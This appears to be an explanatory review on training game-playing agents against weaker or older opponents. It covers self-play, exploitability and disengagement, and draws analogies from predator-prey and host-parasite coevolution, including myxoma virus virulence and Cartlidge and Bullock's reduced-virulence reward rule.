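# Training agents against weaker adversaries: does it make them more robust?

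## What "weaker" and "robust" mean when agents train against each other

In competitive training, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by playing against other programs. This program, called the learner, plays the same game thousands or millions of times, and an algorithm adjusts it after each batch of results so that it wins more often. Researchers have trained agents this way for Go, poker and video games, and also for tasks that are games only in the mathematical sense, such as one drone chasing another. What the learner picks up depends heavily on its opponents, which are usually the strongest available. But some researchers have argued, at least since the evolutionary computing work of the 1990s, that including some weaker opponents makes an agent more robust, meaning that it fails less often against opponents it has never met.

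"Weaker" and "robust" can each mean more than one thing, and evidence about one meaning may not apply to another. A weaker opponent might be a beginner or a handicapped expert. A robust agent might cope with opponents it has never met, or withstand an attacker that has trained against it for weeks.

### How competition trains an agent

In the simplest case there are two agents and the reward is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Let u(π, σ) be the average payoff to an agent that follows strategy π against an agent that follows σ. An opponent is any agent that the learner meets, and an adversary is an opponent whose own reward rises when the learner does badly. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the adversary chooses its strategy to minimise the learner's reward, and the learner chooses its own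 to maximise it.

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary selection are two families of algorithm that use results to improve agents. In reinforcement learning, the agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The algorithm raises the probability of actions that brought more reward than expected. In evolutionary selection, the members of a population compete, the winners leave more copies in the next generation, and small random mutations make the copies differ.

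In both families, success against opponents can stand in for a direct measure of quality. *Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a doctoral thesis on evolutionary algorithms of this kind, uses tennis to show why this is attractive, since victories are easy to count even though it is hard to define what makes a good player. But a victory only measures a player's quality relative to the opponent. If both sides keep changing, a player may win 60 per cent of its games two weeks in a row while playing at quite different levels.

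The easiest opponent to obtain is a copy of the learner, and training against current or past copies is called self-play. In its simplest form, the learner plays only its latest version. To include past versions, the training program saves a checkpoint (a frozen copy of the agent) at intervals and adds it to an opponent pool, from which it draws one opponent for each training game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes several rules for the draw. Under fictitious self-play, version i plays each of its i − 1 predecessors with probability 1/(i − 1). Other systems favour recent versions. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) gives the latest checkpoint a probability p and divides the remainder equally among the older ones. With p = 0.5 and eleven checkpoints, each of the ten older ones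 has a 5% chance of being drawn for each game.

The opponent is drawn once per game and stays fixed until the game ends. This gives the learner an ordinary single-agent problem, which it would not have if it played against its current self, because that opponent changes with every update. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (2019) describes the whole pool as one opponent with a mixed strategy, meaning an opponent that picks a plan at random before the game and sticks to it. A pool can also contain programs that are not descended from the learner. In *ShuttleArena*, a simulated badminton game, Ding (2026) reserves 5 to 10 per cent of the draws for simple rule-of-thumb players.

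### Best responses, minimax and exploitability

Describing how good an agent is against opponents in general requires some ideas from game theory. A best response to σ is the strategy π that maximises u(π, σ), so it is specialised to one opponent or one mixture of opponents. A minimax strategy is more cautious. It is the strategy that does best against whichever opponent hurts it most. In symbols, it maximises, over π, the minimum over σ of u(π, σ).

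The exploitability of a fixed agent π is how far its worst-case payoff falls below v, the payoff that a minimax strategy guarantees. In a symmetric zero-sum game, v is zero, so exploitability is what the best possible attacker wins on average against π.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win can be scored as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to throw paper. It beats rock (½ × 1), draws with paper and loses to scissors (¼ × −1), so it gains 0.25 per game on average, which is the player's exploitability. A player who throws each with probability one third has an exploitability of zero.

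In larger games nobody can compute the best attacker, so researchers train an attacker instead. *GARIP* (2026), a study of self-play in two-player games, freezes the finished policy, trains a new agent from scratch to beat it, and records the new agent's win rate. This win rate is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, since a better attacker might win more often. In games without a forced ending, a policy may also look hard to exploit merely because it is passive.

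### Four kinds of weaker opponent

An opponent can be weaker because it has had less training, and the standard example is an early checkpoint of an agent. Its mistakes follow a pattern because it has learned some behaviors but not others, and a learner training against it can exploit that pattern.

A weaker opponent can also be one that plays more randomly. One way to create it is to replace a strong opponent's move with a random one on a fraction ε of its turns, so that at ε = 1 every move is random. The errors this introduces follow no plan. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), a paper on a card game with hidden cards, includes a wholly random player among the outside opponents in its tests.

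An opponent can be weaker because it has less power, even if it plays skillfully. A chess master who gives up a rook at the start is weaker in this sense, and so is an adversary that can shove a simulated walking robot only with limited force.

Finally, the designer can change what an adversary gains by winning. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) give the highest reward to adversaries that win a set fraction, such as three quarters, of what the most successful adversary wins. They call this setting virulence, a term from the study of parasites. An adversary under this rule may be as skilful as any other, but it has a different goal. The contest is no longer strictly zero-sum, because beyond a certain win rate another victory reduces the adversary's reward.

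These differences affect what a learner can gain from training. The minimax calculation takes the worst case over a set of possible opponents. Capping an adversary's power or requiring it to randomize removes some strategies from that set. A learner that does perfectly against every capped adversary therefore has a guarantee only within the cap, and it hasn't practised against stronger pushes. Training the adversary less or moderating its reward doesn't change the set, but it does change which opponents the learner meets. In principle, an undertrained adversary can become a full-strength one with more training, without any change to the rules.

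### Three tests of robustness

In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) requires a robust agent in a two-player zero-sum game to do well against any opponent in any variation of the environment. No experiment can check this, and the tests researchers use are narrower.

The mildest test pits the learner against ordinary opponents it hasn't faced before, such as people, hand-written bots or agents from other training runs. None of them were designed or trained to beat this particular learner. The score is usually an average over whichever opponents the researchers could get.

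A harsher test looks for flaws with a trained attacker. The experimenter freezes the learner and trains an adversary against it for as long as the budget allows, which yields the estimate of exploitability described above. Lauffer and colleagues distinguish this from adversarial training, in which the learner keeps adapting while the adversary attacks, with the aim of repairing the learner's flaws. An agent's results during adversarial training therefore don't measure how it would fare once it stops learning.

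The remaining test changes the environment, for example by adding walls to a maze or sharper bends to a race track. Raw scores are a poor measure of robustness in this test because some environments are harder for every agent. Samvelyan uses regret, the gap between the agent's score and the score of the best possible agent in the same environment. A car that scores 70 on a track where the maximum is 72 has a regret of 2, while one that scores 80 where the maximum is 95 has a regret of 15, despite its higher score.

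An agent can pass one of these tests and do poorly on another. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can beat the even mixture on average, but the mixture only breaks even against a stranger who always throws rock, while a less cautious player would throw paper and win every round. *Alpha-Kitten* reports a similar result in practice. The training recipe that came first against all four kinds of outside opponent finished near the bottom when the trained agents played each other.

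### Disengagement, cycling and forgetting

The case for weaker opponents rests on three ways in which competitive training goes wrong.

Disengagement happens when one side always wins, so the results no longer show which agents are better and learning stops. Cartlidge's example is A-levels, the school-leaving exams of England and Wales. In 2003, 38.9 per cent of mathematics candidates received the top grade, and universities found it increasingly hard to tell the best applicants apart.

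Agents that lose every game stop improving under both evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning. In an evolving population, if every member loses every contest, all have the same score and selection is random. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that mutations keep accumulating unchecked, so a population that was near its best is likely to deteriorate. In reinforcement learning, a common update multiplies the change in each action's probability by the action's advantage, which is the return it brought minus the return the agent expected. If every game ends in −1 whatever the agent does, the expected return is also −1, so the advantage is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from.

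The same reasoning applies to a learner that always wins. Samvelyan notes that fictitious self-play can waste many games on much weaker past versions of the agent, which provide only a weak learning signal. So a weak opponent can either cause disengagement or fix it, depending on how strong the learner is at the time.

Cycling means that strategies replace one another in a loop without overall progress. In rock-paper-scissors, if a learner plays rock, its opponent learns to play paper. The learner then switches to scissors, the opponent to rock, and the learner to paper. Each switch improves play against the current opponent, but after enough switches both sides return to their original strategies.

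Forgetting is the loss of an ability to beat earlier opponents. A tennis player who spends a year practising only against baseline hitters may start losing to a net-rusher she used to beat. She may be a better player overall, but her old skill has decayed because no recent match called for it. Forgetting can happen without cycling, but it makes cycling more likely, since a strategy that everyone has forgotten how to counter can win again.

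Recent work still reports both problems. *AgilePE* (2026), on pursuit between drones, lists them among the failures of naive self-play, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how agents that take turns adapting to a frozen rival overfit to that rival and forget how to beat its predecessors. The problems don't arise in every game, though. *GARIP* includes a small board game in which plain self-play does not cycle, and a remedy for cycling only hindered the agent there.

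### Older opponents and weaker opponents

An older checkpoint is not always a weaker one. In a transitive game, an agent that beats a second agent also beats every agent the second one beats, so each successful round of training makes the newest version the strongest. But many games are not transitive. Suppose a learner, D, has three earlier checkpoints, A, B and C, ordered from oldest to most recent. The invented figures below show each row agent's wins minus losses in 100 games against each column agent.

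| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (oldest) | – | −20 | −60 | +20 | −20 |
| B | +20 | – | −40 | −70 | −30 |
| C | +60 | +40 | – | −40 | +20 |
| D (learner) | −20 | +70 | +40 | – | +30 |

D has the best average and A has a poor one, but A wins 60 of its 100 games against D. D beats C and C beats A, so the three form a cycle. Older agents aren't always weaker either, since A is older than B and has a better average.

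If D trains only against C, its record of +40 doesn't show that it loses to A. Training against a pool that draws A one game in three would reveal this. If these four are the only possible opponents, D has an exploitability of 20 points per 100 games. A mixture that plays as D half the time, as A a third of the time and as C a sixth of the time has none, because it at least breaks even against all four. This is the minimax strategy, and it uses the old, weak A twice as often as the much stronger C because A is the one that beats D.

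Ding found a milder version of this in real checkpoints. Later badminton agents usually dominated earlier ones, but some that were strong against recent opponents remained vulnerable to an older style. Each pairing played only 200 rallies, so scores near even are uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and only the larger reversals deserve much weight.

Researchers have drawn four different recommendations from these problems:

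- Moderate the adversary's reward, so that adversaries which sometimes lose do better than adversaries which never do, and the learner always has something to learn from.
- Start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the learner improves, so that neither side runs away from the other.
- Keep old opponents in the pool, so that the learner goes on practising against styles it would otherwise forget.
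- Train against the strongest opponents available, because they find the flaws that weaker ones leave alone.

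## Predators, parasites and the biological analogy

Competitive training takes much of its vocabulary from evolutionary biology, including "arms race", "parasite" and "virulence". Biology has also supplied some of the argument for weaker adversaries. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that natural parasites vary widely in the harm they do, from cholera to the common cold, whereas adversaries in a coevolutionary algorithm are usually rewarded for beating as many opponents as they can. They ask whether algorithms might benefit from making virulence more like it is in nature, and they cite the history of a virus in Australian rabbits. That history is evidence for training against weaker adversaries only if parasites become mild for reasons that also apply in training, and if exposure to mild parasites leaves hosts better defended.

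### The Red Queen hypothesis

In 1973 the American biologist Leigh Van Valen published fossil evidence that a species' chance of dying out does not depend on how long it has existed. Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, explains that if a group starts with N₀ species and loses them at a constant rate k per million years, N(t) = N₀e^(−kt) remain after t million years. Half are gone after (ln 2)/k million years. With an illustrative k of 0.1, half die out in about 7 million years, and half of the rest in the next 7 million.

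The pattern was surprising, because natural selection ought to make a lineage better at surviving. Van Valen's explanation was that much of any species' environment consists of other species, which are adapting too. When prey get faster, for example, their predators need better eyesight or more speed. He named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. As Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues summarize it in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), species must keep evolving to survive their evolving enemies, yet their average fitness does not change.

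Palaeontologists still dispute the paper's extinction law, and Nautilus reports that researchers at the University of Zurich refuted it for sharks and rays, using 20,000 fossils from the past 145 million years. Climate and geology may also matter more than enemies over very long periods. There is much better evidence for the paper's other claim, continual coevolution over short periods, which is the one that competitive training resembles. An agent in self-play wins about half its games against its latest copy, however much both have improved.

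### Running for life and running for dinner

An adaptation in one species can provoke a counter-adaptation in another, and repeated rounds of this may lead to runaway escalation. Dawkins and Krebs, in *Arms races between and within species* (1979), call this an arms race and discuss what might put one side ahead. Among other factors, they suggest the life-dinner principle. A rabbit that loses a chase dies, while a fox that loses one only misses a meal, so selection should act more strongly on rabbits and keep them ahead.

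*Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* (McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, 2024) tested this informal argument with two mathematical models. In the first, an animal's fitness is its expected lifespan. Each predator makes *a* attacks per month, each attack succeeds with probability *p*, and there are *n* prey per predator, so predation kills prey at a rate of *ap*/*n*. Predators starve at a rate of *b*/(*ap*), where *b* measures how badly they cope with failure. Both species also die of other causes. The strength of selection is the proportional gain in lifespan from a small favourable change in *p*. For each species, the formula reduces to 1/*p* multiplied by the share of deaths caused by the contest (predation for prey, starvation for predators).

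Suppose there are ten prey per predator, and each predator attacks once a month and succeeds half the time. Predators then kill 5% of the prey each month. If other causes kill another 15%, predation accounts for a quarter of prey deaths. If starvation accounts for half of predator deaths, selection is twice as strong on the predators, even though a predator loses only a meal when an attack fails. This illustrates the rare-enemy principle, which holds that abundant prey evolve little in response to an enemy that most of them seldom meet. McLean and colleagues conclude that this principle easily outweighs the life-dinner effect, since prey usually outnumber their predators.

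Something similar probably happens in an opponent pool. An opponent that the learner meets in one game out of a hundred has little influence on the learner's updates, even if it wins every time, because it causes few of the learner's losses.

The second model gives each animal a running speed, and the faster animal wins. Speeds within each species follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If d is the difference between the two averages, a small gain in speed changes p by an amount proportional to e^(−d²/4), for both species. This factor falls from 1 at d = 0 to about 0.02 at d = 4, where predators, if they are the faster side, catch more than 99 per cent of the prey they chase. Slightly faster prey get caught anyway, so selection for speed weakens in the slower species as well as the faster one. This gradual form of disengagement follows from the structure of the contest and requires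 no assumption specific to living things.

In the model, however, the gap between predators and prey did not usually grow indefinitely. It often settled at a size where some attacks succeeded and others failed. If predators were rare enough, it could also settle where nearly every attack succeeded. It never settled where nearly every attack failed, because hungry predators are under strong selection to improve. A disengaged population in an evolutionary algorithm lacks this pressure.

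### Testing bacteria against past and future viruses

An arms race implies that later generations could beat earlier ones, but coevolution can also go in circles. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, which lets rarer types do well and become common. The parasites then adapt to those and lose their ability to infect the earlier types. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. It combines what researchers who work on game-playing agents call cycling and forgetting.

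Researchers can't tell the two processes apart by testing contemporaries against each other, because each side's adaptations offset the other's. But many microbes survive freezing, so researchers can store samples throughout an experiment and later test hosts from one date against parasites from earlier and later dates. This is called a time-shift test, and it is the same procedure as playing an agent's checkpoints against each other. The usual subjects are bacteria and the viruses that infect them, called bacteriophages (or phages).

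*Phage-driven coevolution reveals trade-off between antibiotic and phage resistance in Salmonella anatum* shows how such a test works. The researchers grew bacteria and phages together through a series of transfers, then paired phages with bacteria from the same transfer, an earlier one and a later one. A steady rise in infectivity or resistance from past to future opponents indicates an arms race, while a peak or trough along the way indicates fluctuating selection.

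*Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution* reports how often phages infected bacteria from several dates. The probability of infection was 0.0005 for phages from day 4, 0.004 for day 8 and 0.015 for day 12. The estimates are imprecise, and the rise between days 8 and 12 falls just short of statistical significance, but the rise from day 4 is clear. The day 12 phages were about thirty times as infective as those from day 4 and still failed more than 98 per cent of the time, so a population can improve against both old and new opponents while losing to nearly all of them.

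Longer experiments complicate this. The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* describes work on the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and one of its phages. Buckling and Rainey found an arms race, in which bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages and phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria. Hall and colleagues, using the same organisms, saw the arms race give way to fluctuating selection as resistance and infectivity levelled off. Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage and phages that infected every bacterium, so the organisms hadn't run out of useful mutations. These generalists failed to take over, probably because broad resistance and broad infectivity have drawbacks. Another team found fluctuating selection in soil, where growth is harder than on laboratory agar, perhaps because the poorer habitat made those drawbacks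 greater.

The circling pattern also appears outdoors. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* describes a study in which researchers collected phages monthly for six months from the leaves of eight horse chestnut trees. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from their own time or the recent past. According to *Understanding the ecology and evolution of host–parasite interactions across scales*, they were less likely to infect bacteria from four months earlier.

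In many early experiments, coevolution stopped altogether. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, a review of the field, reports that coevolution between *E. coli* and various phages lasted between half a cycle and one and a half cycles. In a full cycle, the bacteria evolve resistance and the phages then overcome it. Each time, a resistant bacterium appeared that the phage could not evolve to infect. Lenski and Levin attributed this to the bacteria having more ways to change than the phages had to respond. This outcome is close to disengagement, and the same kind of built-in advantage often causes disengagement in algorithms.

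None of these experiments compares a strong adversary with a deliberately weakened one, so they do not directly test the case for weaker adversaries. They are more informative about old opponents. In an arms race, as *Phage therapy for Klebsiella pneumoniae* explains, evolved bacteria remain resistant to ancestral phages, so meeting those phages again would do little to improve their defences. Under fluctuating selection, bacteria lose old defences, which renewed contact with old phages could in principle preserve. Whether old opponents are worth keeping depends on which process is under way, and the *Pseudomonas* work suggests that one can turn into the other during a single run.

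### Why a parasite might be mild

Biologists define virulence as the loss of fitness that an infection causes its host. They once expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness, since a parasite that kills its host cuts short its own chance to spread. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Anderson and May proposed the trade-off theory instead, which holds that natural selection favours whatever level of virulence spreads the parasite best, and that this level may be well above zero.

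Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain it through R₀, the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population of susceptible hosts. A simple version is

R₀ = β(α) / (μ + α + γ).

Here α is virulence, measured as the extra death rate that the infection causes. β(α) is the rate at which an infected host passes the infection on, and it depends on α because a parasite that multiplies faster is usually both more infectious and more damaging. The other two symbols are μ, the rate at which hosts die of other causes, and γ, the rate at which they recover. The three rates in the denominator add up to the rate at which infections end, so the average infection lasts 1/(μ + α + γ). R₀ is the rate of new infections multiplied by that duration. (The number of susceptible hosts also affects transmission, but if it is constant it can be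 absorbed into β.)

Suppose β grows as the square root of α, so that β(α) = c√α for some constant c. Setting the derivative of R₀ with respect to α to zero gives

(μ + α + γ) / (2√α) = √α,

so μ + α + γ = 2α, and the best virulence is α = μ + γ. This is neither zero nor the maximum. If μ + γ is 0.1 per day and c is 1, R₀ peaks at about 1.58 when α is also 0.1. A parasite a quarter as virulent and one four times as virulent both manage about 1.26. At the peak, exactly half of all infections end with the disease killing the host, so the best level for the parasite may be far from mild by the host's standards.

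An intermediate optimum requires transmission (β) to increase more and more slowly as virulence (α) rises. If transmission is proportional to virulence, so that β = cα, then R₀ is cα/(μ + α + γ), which keeps rising towards c as α increases, and selection always favours higher virulence.

### The myxoma virus in rabbits

The most famous example of declining virulence is the myxoma virus. It causes a largely harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American relative of the rabbit, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. In 1950 scientists released a Brazilian strain in Australia to control the European rabbits established there. It killed tens, if not hundreds, of millions of them within a few months, according to Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*.

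Biologists could follow what happened next unusually well because laboratory rabbits belong to the same species as the wild ones and had not evolved resistance. They injected small groups of laboratory rabbits with a low dose of each virus they collected, then recorded how many died and how soon. The wild rabbits were evolving along with the virus, so the biologists needed the laboratory rabbits as a fixed standard for comparing the viruses.

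The released strain killed 99.8 per cent of infected rabbits, typically in 10 to 12 days. According to *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, slightly less deadly strains, which killed 90 to 99 per cent, had become dominant within two years, even though people were still releasing the original strain. Between 1951 and 1980, most viruses from the field killed 60 to 95 per cent, and rabbits survived for 17 to 28 days on average. Mosquitoes and fleas pick up the virus from swellings on a sick rabbit's skin, so a rabbit that lives longer can infect more others. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that very mild strains also did badly because the rabbit's immune system could control them.

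Wild rabbits evolved resistance, and the virus became more dangerous again. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most isolates from the 1990s gave non-resistant laboratory rabbits a lethal immune collapse resembling septic shock, which the viruses of the 1950s had not done. Some of the 1990s isolates killed faster than the original strain. Kerr and colleagues then tested five viruses from 2012 on susceptible rabbits. Three killed every animal within 9 to 13 days and a fourth was nearly as deadly, but five of the six rabbits given the fifth were still alive when the trial ended on day 19. The team cautions that deaths from the newer viruses involve overwhelming bacterial infection, which makes the viruses' virulence hard to compare with that of earlier strains.

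The formula gives one reason why resistance could raise virulence. In the worked case, the best virulence is μ + γ, so if rabbits evolve a higher recovery rate γ, the best virulence rises by the same amount.

Laboratory rabbits from a new supplier were partly resistant, and a 1993 virus that had killed susceptible rabbits in 11.7 days on average took 16.5 days to kill them. Little, Shuker and colleagues (2010), in *The Coevolution of Virulence*, argue more generally that virulence depends on both parasite and host. Similarly, the strength of a training opponent depends on the agent it trains against.

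### Objections to the trade-off theory

Ebert and Bull, in *Challenging the trade-off model for the evolution of virulence* (2003), doubt that myxoma is much of a test of the trade-off model. The virus was infecting a species that was not its natural host, and people had chosen an unnaturally lethal strain. Selection against such an extreme strain does not show that the trade-off controls virulence within its ordinary range. They also note that researchers had rarely checked whether real transmission curves flatten the way the theory requires.

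Some diseases don't fit at all. More than 99 per cent of polio infections cause no symptoms, and paralysis occurs when the virus gets into the nervous system, which does nothing to help it spread. Untreated HIV is nearly always fatal, but much of its transmission seems to happen within months of infection, years before the patient dies, so the eventual death does little to limit the virus's spread. *Death is overrated* looks for a different disadvantage to the pathogen, the chance that severe symptoms lead to detection.

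Even for myxoma, researchers' description of the trade-off has changed over time. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that they first described it as a trade-off between virulence and recovery. In that account, deadlier strains cut infections short by killing their hosts, but hosts that survived took longer to clear them. Researchers linked virulence to the rate of transmission later.

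Cressler and colleagues are more sympathetic to the theory, though they agree that direct demonstrations are surprisingly uncommon. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of the experiments, few of which measure the death, transmission and recovery rates in the formula. They find strong support for one prediction, that parasites passing from parent to offspring evolve to be milder, because they depend on their host's survival and reproduction. Ebert and Bull had already objected that experiments of this kind often rely on extreme conditions, such as comparing parasites that spread only from parent to offspring with parasites that spread heavily between unrelated hosts. The theory is probably right that a parasite can lose out by harming its host, but the size of that loss varies too much between diseases to support a general rule that parasites become moderate.

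### How far the analogy holds

The reason some parasites are mild does not apply to training. Parasites evolve to be mild when mildness helps them spread, and any benefit to the host is incidental. An adversary in a training run doesn't die when it defeats the learner, and the number of copies it leaves depends on the designer's scoring rule. Serial passage experiments in the laboratory are a closer match. Researchers move a pathogen from one animal to the next at regular intervals, so it no longer has to keep its host alive or spread by itself. Ebert and Bull report that such pathogens often quickly become much more virulent. One would expect the same of an adversary guaranteed a place in the next round. Designers who reward adversaries for sometimes losing, as in the reduced-virulence algorithm, borrow the word "virulence" from biology, but they have to justify the reward by its effect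 on the learner.

Biology also does not show that mild parasites produce well-defended hosts. Australian rabbits evolved resistance to a virus that killed most of those it infected, and no comparison population was exposed only to a mild strain. *An offer you cannot refuse* (Restif, 2013) describes a model in which mild parasites and poor defences go together. The parasite can become more harmful once the host's immune system responds. If it becomes at least twice as harmful, selection favours hosts that never respond. Host and parasite can then reach a stable state in which the parasite is mild and the host does not fight it. An adversary and a learner that both gained from a draw might reach a similar state, and the learner would then be unprepared for an opponent that did not play for a draw.

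Defeat also has different consequences in evolution and in individual learning. The rabbits that myxoma killed learned nothing from it. Resistance spread because other rabbits, with different genes, survived to breed, and a parasite that killed every host would have left nothing for selection to work on. A single learner can lose a million games and play again, and it may learn from a narrow defeat which of its moves were better than others. Even in evolutionary algorithms, the programmer usually keeps the population at a fixed size however badly it does. The danger of extinction is therefore no argument against strong adversaries in training, although disengagement remains a danger.

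An agent in training is more like an animal that learns during its own lifetime than like an evolving population. Conservation biologists have exposed prey to unfamiliar predators in the hope that the prey will cope better after release into the wild. Steindler, Blumstein and colleagues reported in 2020 that exposure to a novel predator led naive prey to recognise it by sight, but recognition is only part of survival. To support the claim about weaker adversaries, a trial would have to release animals with no exposure, limited exposure and heavy exposure, and compare how many were still alive months later. Even then, the trial would test the effect of meeting strong opponents less often, because limiting the number of predators makes attacks less frequent without making any individual predator less skilled.

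The analogy carries over best where it depends on the structure of a contest. Selection weakens when one side is far ahead, among both animals and programs. Adapting to current opponents can destroy defences against earlier ones, and only a test against opponents from other times will reveal the loss. "Red Queen" is mostly a name for this kind of continual mutual adaptation, and in the Digital Red Queen experiment it refers to computer programs that evolve to defeat their predecessors.

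The drawbacks of being a generalist are harder to transfer from biology to artificial agents. A bacterium that resists every phage may grow more slowly, which can be enough to stop it from taking over. An artificial agent does not face this trade-off with growth, but its training games and its capacity to store what it learns are limited, and practice against one style may interfere with play against another. The size of these effects depends on the agent and the game, and can't be estimated from phage experiments.

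## The case for rewarding adversaries that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock base their argument for moderating adversaries on how selection works in an evolutionary algorithm. Suppose ten adversaries each play the same five learners. Nine of them win every game. The tenth beats the three weakest learners and loses to the two best, so only its results separate the better learners from the worse. The usual rule rewards every victory, which gives the tenth adversary the lowest score, and it probably leaves no offspring. The next generation of adversaries may then beat every learner, causing the two sides to disengage. To prevent this, Cartlidge and Bullock would give the tenth adversary the highest reward.

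Cartlidge compares a good adversary to a teacher, who has to set work that is neither too hard nor too easy for the class. He also describes a drawback of rewarding total victory. An adversary often wins by exploiting one particular weakness, and its skill may be worthless once the learners with that weakness have died out. The risk of disengagement is greatest when one side has the easier task. Early in training, for example, finding a list of numbers that defeats a sorting program is much easier than finding a program that sorts every list.

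### Earlier ways of restraining adversaries

Researchers had tried to restrain adversaries before. In the 1990s Rosin proposed the "phantom parasite", which slightly lowers the score of any adversary that beats everyone, so that winning every game scores no higher than winning all but one. Ficici and Pollack used two populations of learners, one "friendly" and one "hostile", and rewarded adversaries for losing to the first while beating the second. Cartlidge considers this method too complicated because it needs a third population and assumes an adversary can cooperate and compete at once.

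Juillé and Pollack's method worked well, but only for one problem. Their learners were rules for updating a row of binary cells, and each rule had to determine whether the row had started with more ones or more zeros. The adversaries were the starting rows, which are hardest to classify when ones and zeros are almost equally common. In a later version of the method, a row in which a fraction d of the cells are ones scores |d − ½| if the learner misclassifies it and nothing otherwise. A misclassified row therefore scores 0.01 if 51 per cent of its cells are ones, and 0.10 if 60 per cent are. The highest-scoring adversary is the easiest row that the learner still misclassifies. To write such a formula, the designer has to know in advance what makes a row difficult, and in most games nobody knows what makes an adversary difficult.

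### The reduced-virulence rule

Cartlidge and Bullock wanted a rule that needs only the results of the games. They divide each adversary's score by the best adversary's score in the same generation, and call the result x. If the best adversary won four of its five games, one that won three has an x of 0.75. The adversary's reward is then

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²,

where λ is the virulence, a number between 0.5 and 1 that the designer chooses. The formula is the same as 1 − (1 − x/λ)², which shows that the reward peaks at 1 when x equals λ and falls off equally on either side. At λ = 0.75, a perfect score earns 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625, or 0.89.

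| Adversary's relative score x | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 0.75 | Reward at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The small gap between 0.89 and 1.00 matters because the experiments use tournament selection. The algorithm picks a few individuals at random and copies the one with the highest reward, so only the order of the rewards counts. At λ = 1, the order is the same as under the usual rule. At λ = 0.75, any adversary with a relative score between 0.5 and 1 gets a higher reward than a perfect one, and at λ = 0.5, a perfect adversary gets the same reward as one that never wins. Below 0.5, adversaries would do best by losing more often than they won, so the two sides would be cooperating.

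A designer could instead reward adversaries directly for spreading out the learners' scores. Cartlidge considered this but preferred his own rule because it usually takes less computation and because the designer can tune it to the problem by adjusting λ.

### Counting Ones

The main test of the rule is a deliberately trivial game called Counting Ones. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 bits, all initially 0. In every generation each string played five random opponents, and the string with more ones won. The algorithm copied the winner of each five-way tournament, and each bit in the copy had a 3 per cent chance of mutating. The experimenters could measure a string's true quality by counting its ones, but the algorithm used only wins, draws and losses.

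The experiment made the contest lopsided by giving the adversaries a mutation bias of 0.75, so that a mutated bit became a 1 three times out of four, compared with half the time in the learners. Without selection, the adversaries would drift towards 75 ones and the learners towards 50.

In a typical run at λ = 1, the two populations first improved together, then disengaged twice, from generation 150 to 175 and from generation 250 to 500. Each time they drifted back towards 75 and 50 ones, and they improved again only when chance brought them back together. Cartlidge and Bullock then repeated the run with the same random numbers but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the second disengagement did not happen. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both kept a high standard. The moderated adversaries ended up better than they would have been by drift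 alone.

Cartlidge also tried a bias of 0.9. At λ = 1, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and never recovered, while at λ = 0.75 they again stayed engaged. But switching to λ = 0.75 after they had disengaged made no difference. This follows from the formula. If every adversary wins every game, they all have an x of 1 and get the same reward, whatever λ is. In a separate test, he started populations in a disengaged state and found that the time they took to re-engage did not depend on virulence.

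These are single runs, chosen as typical, but Cartlidge also averaged 50 runs at each of many settings. Lower virulence generally led to fewer disengaged generations, and it helped most when the contest was most lopsided. The phantom parasite did better than λ = 1 but worse than λ = 0.75 when the adversaries had a large advantage.

He also tried replacing the evolving adversaries with random strings, newly drawn in each generation. Most were too good or too bad to distinguish better learners from worse ones, but a few were at the right level, and the learners stayed at around 60 ones. Learners facing moderated adversaries did about 30 per cent better, while learners that had disengaged from strong adversaries fell to about 50 ones. In this game, then, strong adversaries can be worse for learners than random ones.

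### The cost of moderation

Moderation also has a drawback. In the typical run at λ = 1, the learners came close to a perfect string before they disengaged, whereas at λ = 0.75 they were steadier but levelled off below the best solution. Cartlidge measured this drawback by making a single population play against itself, so that it could not disengage. With engagement guaranteed, the most virulent setting was best: after 600 generations, the average string over 30 runs had 99.1 per cent ones at λ = 1, 94.8 per cent at λ = 0.75 and 75.1 per cent at λ = 0.5.

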